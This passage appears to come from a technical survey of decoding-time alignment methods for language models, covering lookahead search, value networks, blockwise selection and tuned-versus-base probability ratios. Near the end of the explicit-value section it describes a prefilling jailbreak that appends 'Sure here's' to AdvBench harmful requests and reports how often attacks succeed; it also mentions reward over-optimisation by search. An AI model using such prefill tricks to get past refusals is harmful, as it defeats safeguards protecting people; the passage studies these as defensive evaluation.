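Unlike a rollout, a trained value network gives its estimate without generating any text, and it can learn from many completions what usually follows a prefix. But it needs training data for each new reward and may be wrong about text unlike that data. Rollouts need no training, and the user can read the text behind each score. However, by Nakshatri and colleagues' count, they require generating k × l extra tokens for every token in the response, or 160 if k is 5 and l is 32.

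Nakshatri and colleagues have a much smaller "draft" model write the rollouts instead of the base model, since most of the text is thrown away. The score then estimates how the draft model would finish the response, which is useful only if the two models would continue in similar ways. Their main method checks this by having the base model review the draft's tokens. If it accepts enough of them and the reward is high, they go straight into the response. Otherwise, the base model takes over, and if the reward stays low, the search returns to comparing the top k candidates.

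### Earlier lookahead search and A\*

DeAL's score has the same form as the one Lu and colleagues used for keyword tasks. In their example, a sentence has to include the word "snow". "Summer" is a more likely next word than "winter", but "snow" is more probable in the continuation after "winter", so their method picks "winter".

Lu and colleagues score a lookahead by the highest probability that the model gives to the missing word at any position along it. This score can rank continuations even when none of them contains the word. In DeAL, h scores the text itself, which loses some information in keyword tasks but allows goals that no list of words can express, such as harmlessness.

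Both papers connect their methods to A\* search, an algorithm from 1968 for finding the best path through a network. A\* adds the score of the path so far to an estimate of the score still to come. It keeps all the partial paths it has found and always extends the one with the highest total, so it can return to a branch it passed over. If the estimate is never lower than the best score still obtainable, A\* is certain to find the best path.

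DeAL does not have this guarantee. Once it rejects a candidate, it never returns to it. Its estimate also errs in the wrong direction, because the reward of one complete rollout can be lower than the best obtainable reward but never higher. In addition, the log-probability in its score covers only the tokens up to the candidate, while h rates the whole extended text, so the score leaves out how improbable the rest of the response will be. Like DeAL, the method of Lu and colleagues borrows the estimate from A\* but discards candidates as beam search does, which is why they named it "A\*esque".

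### Prompting and reranking as special cases

Huang and colleagues point out that two common methods, safety prompting and reranking, fit into DeAL's framework. Safety prompting puts an instruction such as "be helpful and harmless" before the user's question, which changes the start state but not the search. Reranking generates several complete responses by beam search and applies the reward only to those. The table also includes greedy decoding and ARGS, which fit the framework too.

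| Method | Alignment instruction in the prompt | Text that the reward scores |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | No | None |
| Safety prompting | Yes | None |
| Beam search with reranking | Optional | Finished responses |
| Greedy ARGS | Optional | Text up to the candidate token |
| DeAL with lookahead | Optional | Text up to the candidate token and up to l tokens more |

In reranking, beam search keeps partial responses based only on their probability, so it may drop every well-aligned one before the reward model scores anything. Huang and colleagues give this as the reason reranking generally did worse than DeAL in their tests of harmlessness and helpfulness. Prompting influences every token, but nothing checks whether the response follows the instruction. Since the prompt and the reward act on different parts of the search, a user can combine them.

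At least one other method called DeAL works differently. An IBM software toolkit includes an implementation that credits Huang and colleagues but chooses among chunks of text instead of single tokens. By default, beam search generates eight chunks of four tokens, a reward function scores the text so far, and the program keeps the four best and extends each again. The chosen chunks become part of the response, so the program does not look ahead beyond the text it keeps. It also ignores log-probability when choosing chunks. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring text from any round, even if that text is unfinished. Results from this code would therefore be weak evidence about the rule in the paper.

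### Keywords: a goal that a program can check

The first experiments use goals that a simple program can check, so they test the search without relying on an imperfect reward model. The results below come from the 2024 preprint; a later version appeared in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

For CommonGen, Huang and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models from 2023 with and without DeAL, using the same prompt, which asked for all the required words. Inflected forms counted, so "sailed" would count as "sailing". With DeAL, the share of sentences that contained every word rose from 0.62 to 0.80 for Falcon-7B, from 0.71 to 0.85 for MPT-7B and from 0.30 to 0.51 for Dolly-3B.

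Dolly gained the most in absolute terms but still failed the most. DeAL eliminated almost half of the failures for Falcon and MPT but less than a third for Dolly. This is expected if the search depends on the base model. A model that often leaves out several words needs more than one correction, and adding only some of the missing words doesn't improve an all-or-nothing score. In one of the paper's examples, Dolly had to use "field", "look" and "stand". With the prompt alone, it used only "field". With DeAL, it wrote "A field full of flowers looks beautiful", which still lacks "stand".

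A sentence can include every required word and still be poor. Asked to use "cat", "couch" and "pet", Falcon with DeAL wrote about a cat that feels loved by "the pet owner". The sentence passes the coverage check, but "pet" seems to be there mainly for that purpose. On a CommonGen leaderboard from the INK Lab at the University of Southern California, Llama-2-7b-chat covers all the words in 89% of examples, but uses all of them as the right part of speech in only 76%. The 89% also suggests that a search would have less to correct in other chat models of similar size, although the leaderboard's prompts and examples may differ from those of Huang and colleagues.

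A search built for keywords can do at least as well with a weaker model. Lu and colleagues report that their method covered 97.1% of the required words with GPT-2, a model from 2019, without fine-tuning it for the task. This figure is an average over words, but CommonGen asks for at most five words per sentence. Even if every incomplete sentence missed only one word, at least 85% of the sentences must have been complete, which equals DeAL's best result. Their search probably does well because it scores every token in the vocabulary at each step and keeps track of the words still missing, so it can insert a required word that the base model ranks low. DeAL's advantage is its generality, which a goal this simple doesn't require.

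### Ten-word summaries: what the candidates allow

The second experiment separates the effect of the prompt from that of the search. The task was to summarise each of 176 news articles from the XSUM dataset in one sentence of at most ten words. Huang and colleagues put this limit in the prompt with ordinary decoding, only in DeAL's heuristic, or in both. Human annotators and ChatGPT-3.5 rated the summaries for faithfulness to the article, relevance and coherence.

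The models often exceeded a length limit stated in the prompt. In the paper's examples, Falcon wrote summaries of 19 and 26 words when asked for no more than ten. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, found that the newer LLaMA 3 also struggles to hit a requested length without examples, and that its accuracy depends heavily on whether the length is specified in words or another measure.

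DeAL improved adherence to the limit, but when the prompt did not mention the limit, the summaries got worse on all quality ratings, especially faithfulness. One article is about Rob Donn, a poet born in 1714, and a wall hanging that will show scenes from his life. With the limit only in the heuristic, Falcon produced "1714-died poet's work to be recreated in Strathnaver". This is eight words long but turns the year of birth into a year of death and leaves out the wall hanging. With the limit in both the prompt and the heuristic, Falcon produced "Wall hanging to celebrate Rob Donn's life and work", which is short and correct.

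Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the candidate tokens. Instruction-tuned models tend to write long summaries unless the prompt asks for short ones, so without such a prompt, few of the five most probable tokens at each step lead to a good short sentence. The heuristic can only choose among those five. If none begins a short, accurate summary, it favours whichever continuation ends soonest, even if that one is garbled and a longer one is accurate.

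Sometimes the search cannot find even a garbled summary within the length limit. For an article about a man who died after a lifeboat crew pulled him from the water, DeAL produced a 15-word summary when the prompt did not state the limit. The summary began as a full sentence naming the rescue service and the lifeboat, and after that opening it could no longer finish within the limit. When the prompt also stated the limit, Falcon began in the style of a headline, with "Dead man pulled from water", and finished in eight words. The instruction changed which tokens were probable from the first word on, which gave the search good options to choose from.

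Putting the word limit in both the prompt and the heuristic does not ensure accuracy, because the heuristic only counts words. An article about a race in which competitors carry a partner describes the winners as a man and "his partner", and adds that entrants need not be married. Even with both, MPT called the winners a "married couple".

These results qualify a stronger claim that Huang and colleagues make in the same paper, that a large enough beam and a long enough lookahead can force a model to behave in any desired way, given more computation. This is true in the limit, since a search over the whole vocabulary could reach every possible response. But with k = 5, a token that the base model ranks sixth cannot be selected, however large λ is. Raising k to 50 would let in more tokens but require ten times as many rollouts. A sentence in the prompt achieved much of the same effect with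 almost no extra computation.

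## Explicit value functions: networks trained to score unfinished text

An explicit value function, or prefix scorer, is a network that takes a prompt and an unfinished response and scores the response directly, without DeAL's rollouts. Researchers train prefix scorers toward different targets, and the target determines what the score means.

### Regression on the final reward

The simplest approach gives every prefix the label of the finished text. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, did this for yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a translation is formal. They cut each labelled text after every token and trained a classifier to predict the final label from the prefix. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the next token z:

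π(z | y≤t, a) ∝ π_ref(z | y≤t) · P(a | y≤t, z)

where a means that the finished text has the attribute. To save computation, they applied the classifier only to the 200 tokens that the base model considered most probable.

This is the soft-value rule for an attribute that a text either has or doesn't have. If the reward is 0 for texts with the attribute and minus infinity for the rest, exp(V_soft/β) is the probability that the base model's completion will have the attribute.

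Because the labels come from finished texts, the classifier can favour words that help the text meet a condition later. In one test, the model had to complete a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. After a line ending in "fear", FUDGE put "pretty" before "clear", which moved the rhyme from the eighth syllable to the tenth. FUDGE met all the conditions for 44% of 154 first lines, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model, GPT-2 Medium. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, so the automatic checker was a narrow measure of poetry.

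Reward models output numbers instead of yes or no, so Mudgal and colleagues turned the classifier into a regression, which they call CD-FUDGE. The base model writes a response y, the reward model scores it, and training minimises

½ Σ_t (V(y≤t) − r(x, y))²

where V is the network's output. If a prefix leads to different endings in different responses, the squared error is smallest when V equals their average reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, on average, this loss gives the same gradient as training on the true mean value would. The proof requires that the base model wrote the responses. If people or another model wrote them, the network learns the average reward of those writers' continuations.

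The same regression can produce the soft value if the target is exp(r/β), as in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025). The average target is then exp(V_soft/β). In the earlier two-token example with β = 0.25, the two endings after B have targets of 54.6 and 1, which average 27.8, so the soft value is 0.83. But when high rewards are rare, a few huge targets dominate the loss, so the regression is as hard to do reliably as averaging over samples.

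### Learning from the values of the next tokens

A single final reward is a noisy training target. Suppose a prefix is one token from the end. In 70% of cases the base model chooses an ending with a reward of 1, and otherwise it chooses one with a reward of −1. The mean reward is 0.4, but each sampled response gives a target of either 1 or −1.

CD-Q, the other training method of Mudgal and colleagues, relies on the Bellman equation, according to which a prefix's mean value is the average of the mean values one token later. The target for an unfinished prefix is

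v_t = Σ_z π_ref(z | x, y≤t) · V(y≤t, z)

and the target for a finished response is its reward. Each update treats v_t as a fixed number, even though it comes from the network in training.

Suppose the network initially outputs 0 for all text. In the first update, the finished responses have targets of 1 and −1, but the prefix has a target of 0.7 · 0 + 0.3 · 0 = 0, which the network already outputs. Once the network has learned the two final rewards, the second update gives the prefix a target of 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · (−1) = 0.4. Information about the ending thus moves back through the response one token at a time, and the target no longer depends on which ending the model sampled.

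However, errors in the network's estimates also affect the targets for earlier prefixes. If the network rated the good ending at 0.5 instead of 1, the prefix's target would be 0.05. CD-Q also needs the base model's probabilities throughout training, although the training responses can come from any source.

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) introduces VAS, which combines the two kinds of target. VAS samples responses from the base model and uses them to train a separate network by temporal-difference learning, which mixes the final reward with the network's estimates for later prefixes. At one extreme of the mixing parameter, the training becomes regression on the final reward. During decoding, VAS uses the network to score the k most probable tokens and gives every other token the average of those scores. The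 paper presents the resulting mean-value rule as the optimum of the RLHF problem, but this is approximately true only when guidance is weak.

Mean values are convenient when there are several objectives, because the mean value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the separate mean values. This is not true of soft values. Han and colleagues could therefore train separate networks for a summary's accuracy, coverage and conciseness, and add their outputs during decoding. Mudgal and colleagues found that their scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer, so they used the same property to subtract a length score. This limited the replies' length but reduced the gain in quality.

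### The critic left over from PPO

PPO trains a second network, the critic, which is already a value function for unfinished text. Developers usually discard it, but *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) recommends saving it and using it during decoding.

The critic is trained to predict the final reward minus the KL penalties for the remaining tokens, assuming the PPO-tuned model writes them. The soft value counts the same penalties but assumes the best possible guidance. If PPO reached the optimum and did not discount later rewards, an accurate critic would output the soft value. In practice PPO falls short of the optimum, so the critic's target is lower than the soft value.

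PPO-MCTS guides the PPO-tuned model rather than the original base model. Before choosing each token, it runs a series of Monte Carlo tree search simulations. Each simulation starts at the current prefix and follows branches that have a high estimated value, a high probability under the tuned model or few earlier visits. It then adds a new prefix to the tree, scores it with the critic and updates the average values along the path. If the simulation reaches the end of a response, it uses the actual reward instead of the critic's score. The decoder then picks the next token based on how often the simulations visited each candidate.

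On HH-RLHF, the search raised the average reward only from 1.72 to 1.75, though its win rate with human judges was five points higher than that of PPO alone. With the reward model in place of the critic, the search scored 1.70. With the critic but no search, the reward fell to 0.89. This drop suggests the critic was too imprecise to choose single tokens, but the comparison is not a clean test of tokenwise guidance, because the version without search used the tuned model's probabilities only to select candidates and then sampled from the critic's scores alone.

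The search helped much more when the task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, raising the success rate from 52% to 87%. Using the critic to pick the best of 50 finished continuations brought no improvement.

### Learning from preferred and rejected openings

PARGS, the method of Rashid and colleagues that gives each prefix the label of its full response, learns directly from human comparisons. For every prefix length i, the loss is

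−log σ(s(y_w, first i tokens) − s(y_l, first i tokens))

where s is the learned score, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The scores therefore reflect how often responses with a given opening won, and those responses are the ones in the preference dataset, whoever wrote them.

PARGS needs only a sample of the possible prefixes for training. On TL;DR, a training set with as many partial pairs as full pairs led to an average reward of 1.64. A set 1.5 times that size raised the reward to 2.32, and larger sets made no clear difference. In the main comparison on TL;DR, PARGS scored 2.36, ARGS 1.57 and CD-FUDGE 0.32. On HH-RLHF, the three scores were −0.88, −0.97 and −1.08, with standard errors of about 0.2, so PARGS's advantage may be limited to summaries.

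Xie and colleagues found that this kind of training can do harm. Their method, SP-PRM, converts an outcome reward model, which scores finished responses, into a process reward model, which scores partial ones. It cuts both responses in a preference pair at the same random points and scores the partial texts with a second reward model, called the reference model. If the opening of the rejected response scores higher, SP-PRM discards the partial pair. Otherwise it keeps the pair and weights it by 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference model's predicted preference. A pair whose reference scores differ by 3 therefore counts 3.6 times as much as one whose scores differ by 0.1.

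The paper also tests the method without the reference model, which leaves essentially the PARGS loss. On HH-RLHF, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training without the reference model lowered the win-or-tie rate of ARGS from 56% to 46%, which is worse than no guidance. With the full method, the rate was 57%. In one of the paper's examples, the version without the reference model produced a recipe ending in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

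A likely reason is that it is often hard to tell which response is better from the first few words. A network trained to fit such labels may learn superficial patterns. Summaries are short, so a few words reveal more of the result, which could explain why PARGS did well on TL;DR.

### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to values that depend on the base model, because the base model is what the user wants to improve. In their example, one prefix leads to rewards of 6 and −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The mean values are 0 and 4, so a decoder that follows them will tend to avoid the only prefix that can lead to the best response. Their method, FaRMA, aims to give each prefix the reward of its best possible completion, which would be 6 for the first prefix.

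Searching all completions is impossible, so FaRMA imposes a condition on neighbouring prefixes:

V(y≤t) = max_z V(y≤t, z)

If this holds at every step, the score at the start of the text reflects the reward of the best ending. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses and the squared difference between the two sides of the condition on prefixes of preferred responses. The network scores every token in the vocabulary in a single call, so finding the maximum takes little computation.

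With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a prefix that can lead to the best response will always score at least as high as any other. But many prefixes would tie, because almost any opening could lead to an excellent response if the next words were "Let me start again". The score doesn't depend on how likely the base model is to write those words, whereas the soft value falls as good completions become rarer.

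Taking a maximum also favours overestimates. If 10,000 tokens had the same true value and the network's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate would be almost 0.4 too high on average.

FaRMA nevertheless reached an average reward of 2.05 on TL;DR, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 0.98 for the base model. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 1.80, 1.63, 1.24 and 1.18, in the same order. FaRMA's lead over PARGS is about two standard errors on TL;DR and less than one on HH-RLHF. Its network is probably still far from the exact maximum, and much of the useful signal may come from its training on full comparisons.

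### When the base model changes

A score for unfinished text is accurate only for the kind of continuation the scoring method assumes. The table shows what each method would need, in principle, if someone replaced the base model.

| Method | Whose completions the score assumes | What a new base model requires |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, CD-FUDGE | The writer of the training texts, usually the base model | New responses and retraining |
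| CD-Q | The base model | Retraining with the new probabilities; old responses can stay |
| VAS | The base model | New responses and retraining |
| PPO critic | The PPO-tuned model | A new PPO run |
| PARGS, SP-PRM | The writers of the preference dataset | Nothing |
| FaRMA | The best possible writer | Nothing |

Scorers can be more portable than this suggests. Mudgal and colleagues trained a CD-Q scorer for Google's PaLM 2-XXS and used it unchanged with two larger PaLM 2 models, one for response length and the other for helpfulness and harmlessness. With both, choosing blocks of text by their scores did about as well as best-of-N. The models belong to the same family, though, and may complete a prefix in similar ways. If the original model usually complied after a certain opening and the new one usually refuses, the mean value of that opening changes.

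Rashid and colleagues criticize Controlled Decoding because its scorer needs fresh samples for every new model. PARGS doesn't need these samples, but its scores may be wrong for the new model because they describe how responses in the dataset tended to turn out, and the new model's responses may turn out differently. FUDGE's classifier must divide text into the same tokens as the base model.

The value network can be much smaller than the model it guides. Han and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter network to guide a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In comparisons scored by GPT-4, the guided responses beat the unguided ones 68% of the time. They also trained a small network on GPT-3.5's attempts to use a home-search tool. Guidance from this network raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 63% to 85% when the prompt included one worked example. The guidance needed only the probabilities of the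 five most likely tokens, which OpenAI's API supplied.

### Choosing tokens or blocks

Tokenwise guidance changes the probability of every next token according to its value. In the blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, the base model writes K candidate blocks of M tokens each, and the decoder keeps the block with the highest score and repeats from there. If a block is long enough to hold the whole response, this is best-of-N with the prefix scorer ranking the responses.

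On helpfulness and harmlessness, CD-Q and CD-FUDGE offered little improvement when applied token by token. Both improved substantially when they chose blocks, though neither matched best-of-N. Increasing the block length to 32 tokens also gave a better win rate for a given KL divergence. Part of that advantage may come from how Mudgal and colleagues estimated the divergence. They summed the best-of-N upper bound over all blocks, which can overestimate the divergence when blocks are short.

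Noise in the scores generally harms tokenwise guidance more than blockwise guidance, because a single token tends to change the value only slightly. If the effects of successive tokens were independent, 32-token blocks would differ in value about 5.7 times as much as single tokens, with roughly the same error in each score. Differences between blocks are therefore easier to detect.

Scoring errors also damage the output less in blockwise selection. If the scores were pure noise, blockwise selection would pick one of the K blocks at random, and the output would read like ordinary text from the base model. A tokenwise decoder would instead multiply each token's probability by a random factor. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 makes a token 148 times as likely relative to the others, which may be enough to put a nonsensical word into a fluent sentence.

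Small errors can also accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues consider three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, and a goal of avoiding c. Correct guidance would produce a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%, the decoder chooses a 52.4% of the time. In 400 tokens, a appears about 210 times instead of 200, a difference of roughly one standard deviation, and the discrepancy becomes more noticeable as the text grows. The error doesn't lower the reward, because every response still avoids c.

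In their other example, the reward does fall. The scorer lags by one token, so the value it gives a prefix doesn't depend on the last token. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, and the decoder behaves exactly like the base model. With blocks of 32 tokens, the same scorer would leave out only the last token of each block.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a decoder that can backtrack. At each step it may add a token or delete the latest one, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values, so it can undo a bad choice even when the low score comes several tokens later. They prove that for a broad class of errors in these estimates, the decoder's accuracy does not decline as responses get longer.

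Other experiments also point to weak signals for single tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that one way of training token-level value models made their scores nearly uniform, especially after the first few positions. The paper's own value models avoided this problem and beat the other value signals tested. Xie and colleagues found that SP-PRM raised the win-or-tie rate of tokenwise ARGS by 0.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.7 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. When the decoder chose chunks of text instead of single tokens, the gains were 6.3 and 4.3 points.

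In one exception, where the reward was the length of the response, CD-FUDGE worked well token by token but poorly with blocks. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that its noisy length predictions caused this, since CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy and CD-Q did well with blocks. Length is unusual because one token, the end-of-text token, has a large and obvious effect on it. A tokenwise decoder can suppress that token directly, whereas most blocks do not contain it and differ little in expected length. Helpfulness depends on many words, so the usual disadvantage of tokenwise guidance applies.

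### How accurate the scorers are

Mudgal and colleagues tested whether their scorers could pick the preferred response in 1,500 pairs from HH-RLHF. The responses were complete, so the scorers did not have to predict how a response would end.

| Model | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CD-Q | 62.4% | 63.1% |

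The value of a finished response is its reward, so a perfect copy of the reward model would also have scored 70.9% on the test pairs. The scorers did about eight points worse, which is almost 40% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. These responses were complete, so uncertainty about how they would end cannot explain the gap. The scorers would probably do worse on unfinished text, where the ending is also unknown.

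Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. It may also have contributed that the reward model learned from HH-RLHF itself, while the scorers learned from the base model's responses to Reddit conversations. The scorers had therefore trained on neither the training pairs nor the test pairs, which would also explain why they did equally well on both. Whatever the cause, CD-Q's less noisy target brought no benefit here.

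A value function with 63% accuracy can still help a decoder that chooses among several blocks many times in a response, as the improvement from blockwise selection shows. But it makes many errors, and a decoder that follows its scores too closely will amplify them. Best-of-N has an advantage because it can apply the more accurate reward model directly.

More accurate values seem to produce better responses. Han and colleagues tested the network by generating ten completions of each partial answer and comparing its estimate with their average reward. Increasing the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples reduced the mean squared error from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the guided model's reward from 0.29 to 0.41. Some of the remaining error comes from the test itself, because an average of ten completions only roughly estimates the mean value.

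### A harmful opening that turns into a refusal

Suppose a user asks how to enter a neighbour's house unnoticed, and the response begins "You could get in through a back window". The next word has a 70% chance of being "and" and a 30% chance of being "but". After "and", the base model nearly always gives instructions, which receive a reward of −1. After "but", it nearly always explains that this would be burglary and refuses to help, which receives a reward of 1. Overall, it refuses 30% of the time. With β = 0.25, the different scores, if accurate, would rate the opening as follows.

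| Score | Value of the opening |
|---|---|
| Reward model that judges only the words so far | About −1 |
| Mean value (CD-FUDGE, CD-Q, VAS) | −0.4 |
| PPO critic, if the tuned model refuses 90% of the time from here | 0.6 |
| Soft value | 0.7 |
| Best completion (FaRMA) | 1 |

PARGS has no fixed place in the table, because its score depends on how often responses with such openings won in the preference data.

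The low mean value is reasonable, because a decoder that has safer openings available should choose them over one that usually ends in instructions. But once the opening has been written, every candidate shares it, and only the difference in value between "and" and "but" matters. Suppose the base model refuses 95% of the time after "but" and 2% after "and". The mean values are then 0.90 and −0.96, and the mean-value rule raises the probability of "but" from 30% to more than 99%. A scorer that responded only to the harmful words might give the two prefixes −0.9 and −1.0, and the same rule would then raise the probability of "but" only to 39%.

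Choosing among blocks makes the problem easier only if each block is long enough to include the turn. Among eight such blocks, at least one contains a refusal 94% of the time. The scorer can then evaluate the refusal directly instead of predicting it, so even an ordinary reward model may choose correctly.

The training data must also contain responses that start badly but end in a refusal. A scorer trained by regression on final rewards can learn from them if the base model sometimes writes them. SP-PRM is likely to discard them. When such a response is the preferred one in a pair, the reference model may score the opening of the rejected response higher, and SP-PRM then removes the pair. This filter prevents repetitive text, but it may also remove the examples that teach a scorer to expect a refusal.

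Xie and colleagues came close to testing this situation with AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. They added "Sure here's" after each instruction, so the model seemed to have already agreed to help and had to recover. Without guidance, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced the harmful output 48.6% of the time. ARGS, which chooses individual tokens, reduced this to 44.2% with the original reward model and 42.8% with SP-PRM. Choosing chunks instead reduced it to 35.6% with the original reward model and 33.2% with SP-PRM. Moving from tokens to chunks prevented more harmful responses than retraining the scorer did, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded.

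## Implicit value functions: the ratio between a tuned and an untuned model

Most prefix scorers need a separate training run. An implicit value function doesn't if a preference-tuned language model and its untuned version are both available. The decoder can compare the probabilities that the two models assign to each token to calculate how much that token raises or lowers the soft value.

### The log-ratio identity

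Solving the optimal token rule for the change in soft value gives

β log(π\*(z | x, y≤t) / π_ref(z | x, y≤t)) = V_soft(y≤t, z) − V_soft(y≤t)

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this equation from reinforcement learning. There, the right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is how much better the expected outcome is after the token than before it.

The log-ratio of a whole prefix is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. In that sum, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

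β log(π\*(y≤t | x) / π_ref(y≤t | x)) = V_soft(y≤t) − V_soft(x)

Here V_soft(x), the soft value of the prompt before the response begins, equals β log Z(x). The soft value of a finished response is its reward.

Suppose a user is locked out of the house and the response is "Call a locksmith", with three tokens. Let β be 0.25. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Text so far | Base probability of last token | Tuned probability of last token | β · log-ratio | Soft value |
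|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | | | | 0.40 |
| Call | 0.30 | 0.67 | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| Call a | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Call a locksmith | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.90 |

The three changes add up to 0.50, which is the final reward of 0.90 minus the prompt's value of 0.40. The decoder has access only to the probabilities, so it can compute the column of changes but not the column of values.

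### Differences, not levels

If every reward in the example were 5 points higher, the optimal model would be the same and the sum would still be 0.50. The ratio can rank prefixes of answers to the same prompt, because they share the unknown V_soft(x), but it cannot show whether the best one is good or compare answers to different prompts. A rule such as "refuse if the value falls below zero" would need an absolute value, which only an explicit scorer can supply.

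Even the sign of the log ratio is a poor guide to whether a response is good. Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that the log ratio, multiplied by β, averages −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) over the base model's own responses, which is negative whenever the two models differ. If developers first fine-tune the base model on the preferred responses, as is common, DPO can lower the probability of those responses while lowering that of the rejected ones even more.

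The identity is exact for the intended reward only if the tuned model is optimal for that reward, and no trained model is. However, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that any tuned model π is optimal for some reward, namely the implicit reward β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The ratio on a prefix is always an exact soft value for this implicit reward, so the ratio's usefulness depends on how closely the implicit reward matches people's preferences.

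This gives the ratio an advantage over an ordinary reward model, which could rank finished responses perfectly while giving all the credit to the last token. A language model's probability for a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for all the responses that begin with that prefix, so if its probabilities were correct for every full response, they would also be correct for every prefix. In practice, preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the accuracy of the model's probabilities for the others depends on how it generalises.

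Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for such generalisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO on TL;DR. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one. The implicit reward was low on the altered words and about the same as before on the others. This is a good sign, because DPO used only judgments of whole summaries, but one illustration doesn't measure accuracy.

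### Ordinary beam search as guided search

Rearranging the identity gives

log π\*(y≤t | x) = log π_ref(y≤t | x) + (V_soft(y≤t) − V_soft(x)) / β

The right-hand side has the same form as DeAL's score, with the soft value in place of the lookahead and 1/β in place of λ. A beam search for the most probable text under a tuned model is therefore already guided by the soft value.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tried this on 256 TL;DR prompts, using GPT-4 to compare each summary with the one people had preferred. Keeping five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer summaries. They interpret this as reward over-optimisation, in which a more thorough search exploits flaws in the implicit value function.

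### Changing β after training

The same ratio lets a user make a tuned model more or less aligned without retraining it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the fact that π\*/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β). Raising the ratio to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), which is what training with a KL penalty of β/λ would have produced:

π_(β/λ)(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^λ

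The method, DeRa, applies this to each token, which amounts to subtracting the base model's logits from the tuned model's, multiplying the difference by λ, and adding the result to the base model's logits. The output comes from the base model when λ = 0 and from the tuned model when λ = 1. Values above 1 go further than the tuned model in the direction of tuning.

The formula is exact for whole responses but approximate for single tokens, because the soft value depends on β. In the earlier two-token example, a model tuned with β = 0.25 chooses B 79% of the time. With λ = 2, DeRa raises this to 93%, while training with β = 0.125 would give 96%. With λ = 0.5, DeRa lowers it to 66%, while training with β = 0.5 would give 61%.

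The approximation also worked well in experiments. Liu, Guo and colleagues tuned a T5-Large model on TL;DR with β = 0.1, then compared DeRa at values of λ from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at each corresponding β. PaLM 2 judged 1,000 summaries per model. The two sets of models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both sets of win rates showed that the original penalty had been too strong.

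In one test, Zephyr-7B, a chat model tuned with DPO on UltraFeedback, was asked how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the response gave instructions. At λ = 1/6 it expressed disapproval of crime but still gave a general overview, and at λ = 1 it advised against the idea. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but words ran together and the text became incoherent. In a separate task, rewriting a list of arguments as prose, λ = 2 reduced invented content, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments verbatim. These failures don't necessarily come from the token-level approximation, since a model retrained with a very small β might fail in the same way.

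DeRa runs two models of equal size, which doubles decoding time and memory. Its developers suggest using it to find a good β and then retraining once at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the mixed distribution.

### Following the ratio alone

A tuned model's probability for a token still includes the base model's probability, so the base model's tendencies affect the text. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) removes that influence by picking the token with the highest ratio of its probability under a DPO model to its probability under the supervised model that the DPO model started from. This is the limit of DeRa as λ grows, where one would expect the text to become incoherent.

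Choosing tokens by the ratio alone can select very unlikely ones. After "at the end of", both models might give "the" a probability of 0.95, so its ratio is 1. A stray token whose probability rose from 0.00001 in the untuned model to 0.0001 in the tuned one has a ratio of 10 and would be chosen instead. DPO also learns from relatively small datasets, which makes the ratio least reliable for rare tokens. The method therefore considers only tokens to which the DPO model gives a high enough probability, and uses the ratio to choose among them.

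According to its abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* consistently beat strong baselines across several benchmarks and model sizes, and its responses can serve as training data when human labels are scarce. But only the filter restrains the search, so the result depends heavily on how strict the filter is.

### Lending a small pair's ratio to a large model

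So far the ratio has guided the model it came from. It becomes more useful if a small pair can guide a large model that nobody has tuned. Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning and choose the next token by

π(z | x, y≤t) ∝ π_large(z | x, y≤t) · π_small-tuned(z | x, y≤t) / π_small(z | x, y≤t)

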